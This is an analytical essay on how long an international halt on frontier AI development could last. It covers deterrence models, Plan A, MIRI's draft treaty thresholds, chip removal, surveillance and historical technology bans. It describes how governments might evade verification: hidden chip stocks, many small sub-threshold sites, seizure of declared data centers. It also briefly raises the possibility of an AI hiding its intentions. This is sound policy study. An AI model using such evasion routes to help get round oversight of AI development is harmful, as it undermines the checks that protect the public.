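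The assumption about growth in computing power matters most for a permanent halt. If neither country's computing power grew, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up under Gan's equations, however long the halt had lasted. Deterrence would take less than half of what each country gains from cooperating, and the halt would not become harder to keep over time.

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year. In the example of the company with sixteen chips, better algorithms and cheaper hardware together produced almost the same growth at today's pace (3 × 1.35 ≈ 4), but only 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43 times a year at the slower pace a ban might produce. If the follower's effective computing power grew at that slower rate, the halt in Gan's example could last about seven years instead of 19 months.

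A freeze on new chips would not by itself make a halt permanent, because better algorithms would still speed up a secret program. A government planning to cheat might instead build extra data centers for permitted work during the halt, which would shorten it. Gan's model includes neither a freeze nor a buildup, because it fixes the growth of computing power in advance.

### Plan A's timetable

Plan A is a scenario in which AI development slows, with a pause near the end. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. Each country declares its chips, and both stop training new models while inspectors set up monitoring. Training then resumes under limits that the two governments raise together. Companies publish their methods but keep their models' parameters private.

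In the scenario, both countries pause AI development in 2035, when systems match top human experts. They use those systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and restart in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare (*First look*, 2026). The scenario recommends this plan but puts its chances at between 3 and 15 percent, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

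Such an agreement is still far off. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cautioned against expecting a treaty from the dialogue on AI that American and Chinese officials planned for September 2026. The 2029 date may also be too late, since the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November.

### A hidden project on 1.5 percent of the chips

The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write parts of the scenario, summarizes the case that neither country could cheat on a large scale. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, find most existing ones in the largest data centers, and use sales records to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve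 itself and give its owner a decisive advantage.

In an open race, the same work takes about a year. The hidden project is so much slower because it has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that goes into open research. In the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research.

By a rough calculation, this could stretch one year of work to more than ten. Under Gan's rule that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, a project with one two-hundredth of the power works at about one fourteenth of the speed, so a year's work takes 14 years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the AI Futures Project assumes computing power matters more, with each tenfold increase making this kind of progress about five times as fast. By that rule, a year's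 work takes about 40 years. The hidden project could save some of that time by copying methods that lawful companies publish, so somewhat more than a decade is a reasonable estimate.

It depends on inspectors doing their job well. If they located only 95 percent of the chips, the hidden project would have over three times as much computing power and would work about twice as fast. By Gan's rule, it would then need fewer than eight years. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own review of verification technology rates much of the core work as not started or not on track. The scenario's supplement, *additional research for plan a*, says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

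Hidden projects would also have trouble replacing worn-out hardware. A commenter on the announcement of Plan A suggested that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that could not obtain new ones would have far fewer working chips by the end of the decade.

### Cheating with the declared data centers

A government could also break the agreement by taking over data centers that inspectors already know about, which would leave much less time to respond. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates from Plan A's figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI self-improvement five times faster, a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

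Inspectors might notice such a takeover quickly and still be too late to stop it. Plan A tries to deter it by placing each country's data centers where the other could destroy them. A leader who hesitated for a few days before ordering their destruction could lose. Forethought doubts that leaders would give the order, because by the 2030s much of the economy would depend on the same facilities and the cheater might already have copied its models elsewhere.

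This objection matters more if an uncontrolled race in 2030 would have been slow and fairly safe, because Plan A's build-up of computing power could then create a new danger. If that race would almost certainly be fatal anyway, a faster one in 2040 could not be much worse. Forethought supports the general aim of slowing down, but leans toward limiting new chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly.

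### Why Plan A's authors prefer a pause with an end

The AI Futures Project also takes seriously an indefinite pause, which it calls Plan S. One author wrote in reply to a reader that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Overall, though, the project prefers Plan A because it doubts that an indefinite pause would last. Even a well-run pause would plausibly "collapse within a decade or so", according to a passage from the scenario quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*.

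Their main reason is political. Treaties end, as the agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons did. If the AI agreement will eventually fail, the authors would rather return to development on purpose, under inspection, than through a sudden race.

The chance that a hidden project succeeds also grows with every year of the pause. An indefinite pause makes such a project more valuable to its owner. Under Plan A, lawful AI keeps improving until 2035, so a secret system would have to surpass something already very capable. If lawful AI had instead stood still since 2030, as under Plan S, a modest advance could put the hidden project ahead of everyone. For example, one author says 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a real one under Plan S.

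Astral Codex Ten adds that falling costs would eventually defeat any inspection scheme between two governments, and that stopping chips and algorithms from improving might require authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown. The risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also accumulates while humanity waits for AI that could help prevent them. The post therefore argues that the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

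The authors also think that more capable AI, used carefully, would help solve the safety problem. Under an indefinite pause, researchers would have only the systems that existed when it began. A reader who expects little help from stronger AI, or who thinks building it is the main danger, has less reason to choose Plan A. The authors accept this and say the choice depends partly on how stable the agreement would be.

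Friedman reports that they themselves see about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would break down or lose much of its force in its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6 percent a year, more than twice the 2.5 percent for the five states in the earlier calculation. At that rate, an agreement reached in 2029 has about an even chance of still being intact in 2040, and about a 4 percent chance of lasting 50 years. This is a strong argument against relying on an indefinite pause, but it also means Plan A has poor odds.

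Friedman thinks the political problem has been underestimated. Inspections can show whether a country is obeying an agreement, but they give it no reason to keep obeying as its leaders and relative power change. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to refuse for that reason. An agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Gan's results show a related conflict. A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond, but if it also gives the leader a larger share of control, the follower has less reason to cooperate.

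### Why one estimate is 19 months and the other more than a decade

Part of the difference is that Gan's cheater, the follower, only has to erase a six-month lead over a rival that isn't advancing, while the hidden project in Plan A has to reach superintelligence, or something close to it, mostly with its own chips.

The cheaters also have different resources. In Gan's model, the follower secretly runs its normal AI program, whose computing power doubles every six months. In Plan A, inspectors control nearly all the chips, including new ones, so the hidden project has only a small stock. Plan A therefore assumes a degree of control that the countries in Gan's model have to pay for. The 19 months also mark when monitoring becomes too expensive, which is well before a cheater is certain to win.

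The two works are not independent evidence, because Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan treats both figures as judgments. If the group has misjudged how quickly China could catch up, Gan's result is based on the same mistake.

Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A must pass, and the scenario's own numbers can be used to run a rough version of it. According to figures quoted by Forethought, computing power in Plan A grows 1.3× to 2× a year from 2034 to 2040, much more slowly than Gan assumes. At those rates, with Gan's other assumptions unchanged, a halt with a clear leader could hold for three and a half to eleven years. Growth in the middle of that range gives a little over five years, just enough for the planned pause from 2035 to 2040.

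But by 2035, under Plan A, China would have nearly caught up with the United States in algorithms and would have over half as much computing power. If the countries were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, the pause would last less than three years at the same middle rate. The pause would also begin with AI at the level of top experts. Gan assumes that such systems make research about ten times as fast as the systems in the main example do, which would shorten the response window further. To last until 2040, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a larger gain from cooperation.

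## Measures to make a halt last longer, and what they cost

Governments could prolong a halt by slowing progress in algorithms and chips, or by reducing the number of chips that inspectors cannot see. These measures range from mild ones that would mainly affect data centers to harsh ones that would affect every home.

### The draft treaty

MIRI published a detailed plan for a long halt in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join. Its main limits are:

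| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or networked | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

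The training limit of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used almost four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms may improve before a treaty takes effect. People could keep using existing models but not retrain them on a large scale. Officials could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses they considered safe.

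Very few private individuals own enough chips for the limit to affect them. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A small group could therefore hide a run that should have been monitored, but completing a forbidden one would take years. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a site with 100,000 chips easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

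Chips at declared sites could keep serving customers if inspectors could verify that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately, but the vast majority of the paper's methods need years of development. Better methods of distributed training would also make limits on connections less effective, because they let chips train together over slower links.

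A cheat could also spread chips over many sites that each stay within the limit. In about a year, a thousand sites with sixteen H100s each could perform as much computation as Grok 4's training used, ignoring the losses from splitting up the work. The treaty would forbid this and require governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales, but not to register every chip.

A country could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. If a country inside or outside the treaty began forbidden work, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centers and, as a last resort, attack them. A small country might well give in, but if the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

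The monitoring itself might be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a 2026 interview about Plan A with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data center at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent. The greater loss is whatever better AI models could have done. Scher and colleagues also concede that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI, hurting companies and investors, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors.

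A halt would also rule out new open-weight models above the limit. Plan A includes a similar ban, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls a real loss of freedom, though companies might stop giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train even without a ban. To compensate, Plan A would have companies publish their methods so that firms in several countries can build comparable models. MIRI's treaty doesn't include this because it restricts the methods as well.

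### How quickly the limits wear out

A limit on chips becomes weaker whenever algorithms improve. To give the same assurance, it has to fall each year by a factor of *a*, the rate of algorithmic progress:

limit after t years = 16 ÷ a^t.

Scher and colleagues use the historical estimate of 3× a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. By then a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored. After four years, so would an RTX 5090 gaming card, which has about a fifth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

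| | a = 1.3 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit after one year | 12.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Limit after two years | 9.5 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Limit after three years | 7.3 | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| Years until the limit is one H100 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Years until the limit is one gaming card | 16.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Slower hardware progress would not stop this, because the limit is on computing power, not money. It would only reduce the number of people who could afford to reach the limit.

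The limits on training also become less effective over time. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, then after about four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start. Anyone could then train, without permission, a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to forbid.

Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. If the limits were lowered repeatedly, they would eventually apply to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it would work. They therefore want to stop algorithms from improving.

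### Restricting research

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also cover distributed training, the design of better AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. In the example of the company with sixteen chips, restrictions on AI methods would lower *a* and restrictions on chips would lower *h*. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities.

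Steady improvement is one reason to restrict research. Another is the risk of sudden advances, which Scher and colleagues worry would leave officials no time to lower the limits. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly matter.

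Restrictions on algorithm research could make a halt last much longer if they worked. A company limited to sixteen H100-equivalents would need 7.1 years to close the gap with Grok 4 if algorithms improved 3× a year, but 30 years at 1.3× and 82 years at 1.1×. Peter Barnett's study of past improvements suggests that limits on computing power alone probably would not slow research that much.

A ban on AI research may be enforceable because relatively few people now work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organizations such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Monitored training runs could use only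 methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists to make them less tempted to sell their skills. A similar program might be a cheap way to keep a few thousand AI researchers from joining secret projects.

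But it would not cover everyone who could make a discovery. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

AI systems can now do some of this research. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 were not clearly able to help much in creating superintelligence, but METR's November results on coding and optimization make that assumption hard to defend. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Employment records would not help inspectors find research done by an open-weight model on a private computer.

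The treaty would also limit free speech by forbidding people to publish, teach or fund prohibited research, which might be unconstitutional in the United States. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that rule violates the First Amendment, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

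When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, readers debated the same question. One wanted to go further than MIRI and, ideally, make it illegal to train as an AI researcher or to pay one. Failing that, the reader would restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime. One of Plan A's authors replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a company's safety claims are sound. This is a particular problem for a conditional halt, which is supposed to end when experts and the public agree that it is safe to resume.

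Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, asked what would happen if the researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Under the reader's proposal, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn the method, and each could then use it in secret. The halt would survive only if each government feared superintelligence enough not to build it, whatever the other did. The reader accepted that this would be very bad, but thought it better than publishing the method and thought the delay beforehand was worthwhile.

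Secrecy would thus reduce the number of people who could misuse a breakthrough, but the two governments best able to exploit it would still have it. Under Plan A, research would instead be published. This reduces the reward for racing to find better methods, because nobody can keep them to themselves, but it also gives every hidden project the results of lawful research. For a halt meant to last many decades, secrecy seems the better choice, because publication cannot be undone and the number of people able to use a published method grows every year.

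Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may not be enough. They want the treaty to last as long as necessary, possibly decades, but say this "may not be practical". Countries outside the treaty might build superintelligence, and member states might build it in secret. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to either accept the risk that it would succeed or take the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

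### Removing the chips and the factories

A halt would be easier to police if hardly any AI chips were left. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger (2026) proposes eliminating both the chips and the factories that make them. The supply chain has a few essential links, nearly all of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. The chipmaker TSMC, for instance, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people to hand in any chips that inspectors missed.

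Removing the chips would greatly lengthen breakout time, the time a defector needs to build a dangerous system after starting forbidden work. A country that already has data centers could leave a treaty and start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the chips and factories were gone, building the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more. That would give other countries plenty of time to notice and respond.

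People would lose much more than under the draft treaty, which lets them keep using today's AI. Krueger argues that consumers would mainly lose AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much in the past decade. That may be too optimistic, because phone chips and AI chips share manufacturing processes, so closing the most advanced factories would affect both. Governments could keep the factories open for phones, but then the equipment and skills for making AI chips would survive too, and breakout time would be shorter.

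On the other hand, Krueger's plan might require less surveillance than a halt that leaves the chips in place. Governments would have to watch the people who know how to build advanced chips, in case they secretly started again, but not the whole population. No single TSMC employee knows how to make the chips, so a few defectors could not easily recreate the company. Krueger fears that if governments wait, they may drift into mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper, or start bombing data centers after a disaster. The plan also becomes less effective with time, as chipmaking knowledge spreads and more chips end up where nobody can find them.

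Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would lengthen the breakout time, but decided against it. They think inspectors could monitor the chips well enough that the extra time is not clearly worth losing all the useful work the chips do.

A reader of Plan A suggested destroying the chip factories, the machines inside them and much of the existing stock of chips. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that it would make hidden chips more valuable, as they would be in Plan S. If a government hides 100,000 chips while lawful companies have 100 million, its hidden stock is a thousandth of theirs. If they have only a million, it is a tenth, and if they have none, that government has the only large AI project in the world.

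Hidden chips would also shorten the breakout time, because their owner would not need to build factories first. The estimate of a decade or more therefore applies only to countries without hidden chips. At the speeds assumed for the sixteen-chip company, 100,000 H100s could do as much computation in about five months as Grok 4's training required. Inspectors would have to find nearly every chip, and Astral Codex Ten reported an estimate that about 1.5 percent of existing chips might escape them.

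The hidden project would lose computing power over time because it could not replace chips that wore out. If half of them failed every three years, an invented but plausible rate, 100,000 chips would fall to about 10,000 in ten years. Better algorithms could make up for this. In the paper's example, a hidden project improves its algorithms 10- to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040. A tenfold improvement would offset the loss of chips, and a hundredfold improvement would give the project ten times the effective computing power it started with. Removing chips therefore works best together with restrictions on research, and it should happen quickly, before governments have time to prepare a hidden stock.

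A milder version would leave existing chips in use and restrict the supply of new ones. A contributor to Plan A wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that heavy supply restrictions might in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, even if algorithmic research continued. That is close to the waits for the sixteen-chip company if hardware improved 10 percent a year, which were 15 years if a ban cut the computing power for experiments tenfold and 28 years if it cut it a hundredfold. MIRI's draft also lets the United States and China cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no country can build up a large capacity before leaving the treaty. Some factories would stay open because companies would still need to replace old chips, and a government could try to cheat by diverting part of their output.

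### Watching ordinary computers

If research continued despite the restrictions, a halt would eventually have to cover home computers. It would have to cover gaming cards after four years if progress ran at 3× a year, or after almost 17 years at 1.3×.

Astral Codex Ten argues that this danger is small under Plan A because Plan A's rules for AI chips would resemble existing American rules for addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, but most people would never notice. According to the post, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly organize that many. If there were too many devices, governments could tax them or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

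This is a good answer for a halt of a few years. Over a longer period, better algorithms would reduce the share of devices needed to train a model of the same ability. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, the share would fall from 5 percent to 0.06 percent in four years. At 1.3× a year, that would take about 17 years. Recruiting that many computers in secret would still be hard, but a criminal group or a large company might manage it. Redesigned chips would help only after people had replaced their old ones, and might be less useful for games and science, which need much of the same arithmetic as AI.

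Bostrom considered a more drastic response in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which imagines a technology that would let almost any small group destroy civilization. He argued that deterring most people would not be enough, because a large population will always include a few who are willing to use such a technology. The police would have to be able to stop nearly all of them before they acted, and governments would have to cooperate closely enough that no country became a refuge. Cheap superintelligence would be such a technology if training it would endanger everyone.

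Bostrom imagined a world in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers analyze the recordings live and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global economic output. At that rate, covering 8.2 billion people would now cost about $1.15 trillion a year.

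Money is therefore not the main obstacle. Bostrom warned that a tyrant could use the same surveillance system. Cameras might also be poorly suited to enforcing a halt on AI, because they may show that someone is typing but not what the computer is calculating. Monitoring the chips would be cheaper and less intrusive, but someone would have to install a monitor in every capable computer and catch anyone who removed one.

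The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably need something like a world government, because a country that broke the pause could become enormously rich and others would be tempted to follow. He compared the problem to tax havens. Nearly all governments would benefit from a minimum tax on capital, yet they have failed to stop a few countries from attracting money with lower rates. A country would gain much more from developing advanced AI than from being a tax haven.

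Matthew Barnett also pointed to falling costs. If training a human-level AI takes 10^24 FLOP, as estimates of the brain's computation suggest, it would have cost about $1 million at 2023 prices. Even if a worldwide ban made hardware ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within a decade. Algorithms would be even harder to control, because people can improve them in small experiments and share them as text. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state. Forcing unwilling countries to join could mean war. Distrust and corruption might also remain after the pause ended, much as communist rule had a lasting effect on political attitudes in East Germany.

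Unlike a tax haven, which can cut its taxes without anyone's help, a small country that wants to train frontier AI cannot make the advanced chips it needs. As long as frontier training requires many of these chips, the countries that control the factories can stop most others without governing them. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would also have a reason to comply that no tax agreement provides. Matthew Barnett's argument becomes much stronger once ordinary computers are enough for training, because no small group of suppliers could then enforce the halt.

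He agreed that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that it was. Someone who shares that view may find even the milder restrictions on research unjustified. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction could accept almost any of these measures if it worked.

Scher and colleagues reply that unchecked development is the greater threat to freedom. They argue that if a company learned to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivaled economic and military power. Their treaty would prevent this with powers governments already have in some form, such as export controls and inspections of nuclear sites. To limit abuse, they suggest defining those powers narrowly, sharing them among several countries and using them transparently.

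The reply is convincing for the treaty's early years, when inspectors would look for large clusters and a few thousand researchers. It is less convincing if the treaty leads to monitoring everyone's computer, because whoever ran that system would also hold enormous power. The draft gives the United States and China a veto over changes to its rules, and citizens of other countries could not vote either government out. The comparison also leaves out Plan A's attempt to spread AI among many companies and countries. That plan might concentrate power less than either a race or lasting surveillance, but it would allow AI to become far more capable than MIRI considers safe.

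## How long past bans on technologies have lasted

Governments and scientists have banned or paused many technologies, and some of those technologies became much easier to make during the ban. The length of those bans gives some idea of how long a halt on AI could last as computing gets cheaper.

### Short pauses and lasting bans

In a 2023 essay on indefinite pauses, Matthew Barnett divided moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became bans with no end date. He put the first three cases below in the first group and the other three in the second.

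| What people stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | 1974 | Scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules in 1975 |
| Health reports from the genetic testing company 23andMe | 2013 | American regulators allowed the first test back in 2015 |
| American funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017, then ordered a new one in 2025 |
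| Nuclear tests | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
| Cloning people | From the 1990s | Dozens of countries still ban it, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a clone |
| Editing genes that children inherit | From the 1990s | Most countries with laws on it still ban it, but a Chinese scientist did it in 2018 |

The moratorium on DNA experiments ended quickly because scientists agreed on ways to do the work safely. Matthew Barnett doubts that AI developers could do the same, since nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. He therefore expects governments would keep extending a temporary pause on AI.

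Nuclear testing does not really belong among the bans that lasted. The 1958 moratorium collapsed after three years, and within two months of resuming tests, the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb in history. The 1963 treaty was a new, weaker agreement.

Human cloning is the most encouraging case for supporters of a permanent halt, because the ban has held while the technique has improved. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only success in 277 attempts. An American company now clones pet dogs for about $50,000, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. However, anyone who broke the ban would have very little to gain. Cloning a person gives a government no advantage over its rivals, and failed attempts can cause miscarriages or produce sick infants.

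Gene editing is more tempting because parents might use it to spare their children a disease. It also became much cheaper after 2012, when scientists introduced the editing method CRISPR. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the bans stayed in place, but by late 2025 American startups were raising money for research on editing embryos. These bans could survive a violation because two edited children do not endanger anyone else, but a halt on superintelligence might not survive its first violation.

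### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids nuclear weapons to every member except the five countries that had tested them before 1967. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. Besides the original five, they are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

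Over the same period, enriching uranium, or concentrating the form of the metal that can sustain a nuclear explosion, became much easier. The early American plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit of enrichment. Modern plants spin the gas in centrifuges and need only about 50. The uranium for one simple bomb takes around 5,000 units, so the electricity required has fallen from about 12.5 million kilowatt-hours, which is what 1,140 households use in a year, to about 250,000, which is what 23 households use.

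Centrifuge plants are therefore much easier to hide. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, which surprised even experts on the country. The designs also spread. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A country that tries to build nuclear weapons despite the ban still faces great difficulties, but more of them now come from other governments. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, North Korea has lived under heavy sanctions since its first nuclear test, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. Most governments have also decided that they are safer without the bomb, often because an ally with nuclear weapons protects them.

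The nuclear case shows that governments can slow the spread of a weapon for more than half a century after the basic science becomes public. But several more countries have acquired nuclear weapons while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force. The treaty also never stopped the five recognized nuclear powers from improving their weapons, whereas a halt on AI would have to bind the strongest countries too.

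### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closer to a halt on AI, because it bans an entire class of weapons for every member. It took effect in 1975 and is still in force. It has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, began to violate it almost immediately.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that worked on weapons under the cover of civilian research. The program as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the program was only after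 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

For almost twenty years, the Soviet Union faced few consequences for cheating on the bioweapons ban. This weakens Peter Barnett's suggestion that outsiders would notice a secret AI program when it recruited researchers, because a closed society hid a workforce much larger than the few hundred critical staff at the leading AI companies. An AI program would at least need data centers, which are harder to disguise than a vaccine factory, though a government could use data centers that inspectors already allow.

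The cost of making a dangerous virus has also fallen. The price of made-to-order DNA fell from roughly $10 a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents twenty years later. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had built the polio virus, whose genome has about 7,500 letters, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. By 2017 a Canadian team had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome has 212,000 letters, for about $100,000.

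A hundredfold fall in cost over twenty years is a fall of about 1.26× a year. Even under a ban, the cost of training an AI system might fall faster, by 1.43× a year (*a* = 1.3, *h* = 1.1). The ban on biological weapons has therefore faced less pressure from falling costs than a halt on AI probably would.

So far, small groups have rarely taken advantage of the lower costs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that an expert at an army laboratory had sent them. Skill seems to have mattered more than the price of materials. Biological weapons are also hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, so most governments lose little by giving them up.

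### Firearms in Japan

The best-known example of a country giving up a powerful technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. By 1575 guns were deciding Japanese battles, and Japanese gunsmiths had improved on European designs. In Perrin's account, the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

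Japanese historians reject this account. They have found that both warriors and villagers kept guns throughout the period (Enomoto 2018, *Giving Up the Gun?*). In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain, a territory ruled by a local lord, had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns for hunting in 1745, and the number of guns later rose. The sword hunt of 1588, which supposedly disarmed the peasants, was mainly meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else. One lord fined villagers who failed to carry short swords.

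The shoguns did, however, restrict gun making. From 1607 they allowed the gunsmiths of Nagahama, a leading center of production, to sell only with official permission, and they later paid them a salary whether or not they made anything. Output at Sakai, another center, peaked in the 1650s and then collapsed. Historians disagree about why. Alexander Astroth, quoted in Perrin's defense in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), argues that the government deliberately ended both manufacturing and innovation. Others think that guns mattered less once the civil wars were over.

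The corrected account of guns in Japan resembles a halt on AI more closely than Perrin's does. The Japanese stopped developing better guns but kept perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 old ones, which they used mostly to hunt and to protect crops, much as people under a halt would keep using today's AI.

A lord who secretly built up an arsenal risked a great deal for little gain. The shogun was far stronger than any single lord and made the lords' wives and heirs live in the capital, in effect as hostages. No foreign army threatened Japan, and guns did not get much better or cheaper there, although they did abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, several lords bought modern rifles from foreign merchants. Two of those lords' domains, Satsuma and Choshu, led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868.

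A worldwide halt on AI would have an advantage over Japan's position, because no outside country could bring in better technology. But the shoguns controlled all of Japan, while a halt on AI would depend on rival governments that control their own armies and data centers.

### Treaties between rivals

Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, are the closest match for one between the United States and China. The treaty limiting missile defenses lasted from 1972 to 2002, when the United States left it. The treaty banning medium-range missiles on land lasted from 1988 to 2019 and ended after the United States accused Russia of cheating. START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011, 14 months after START expired.

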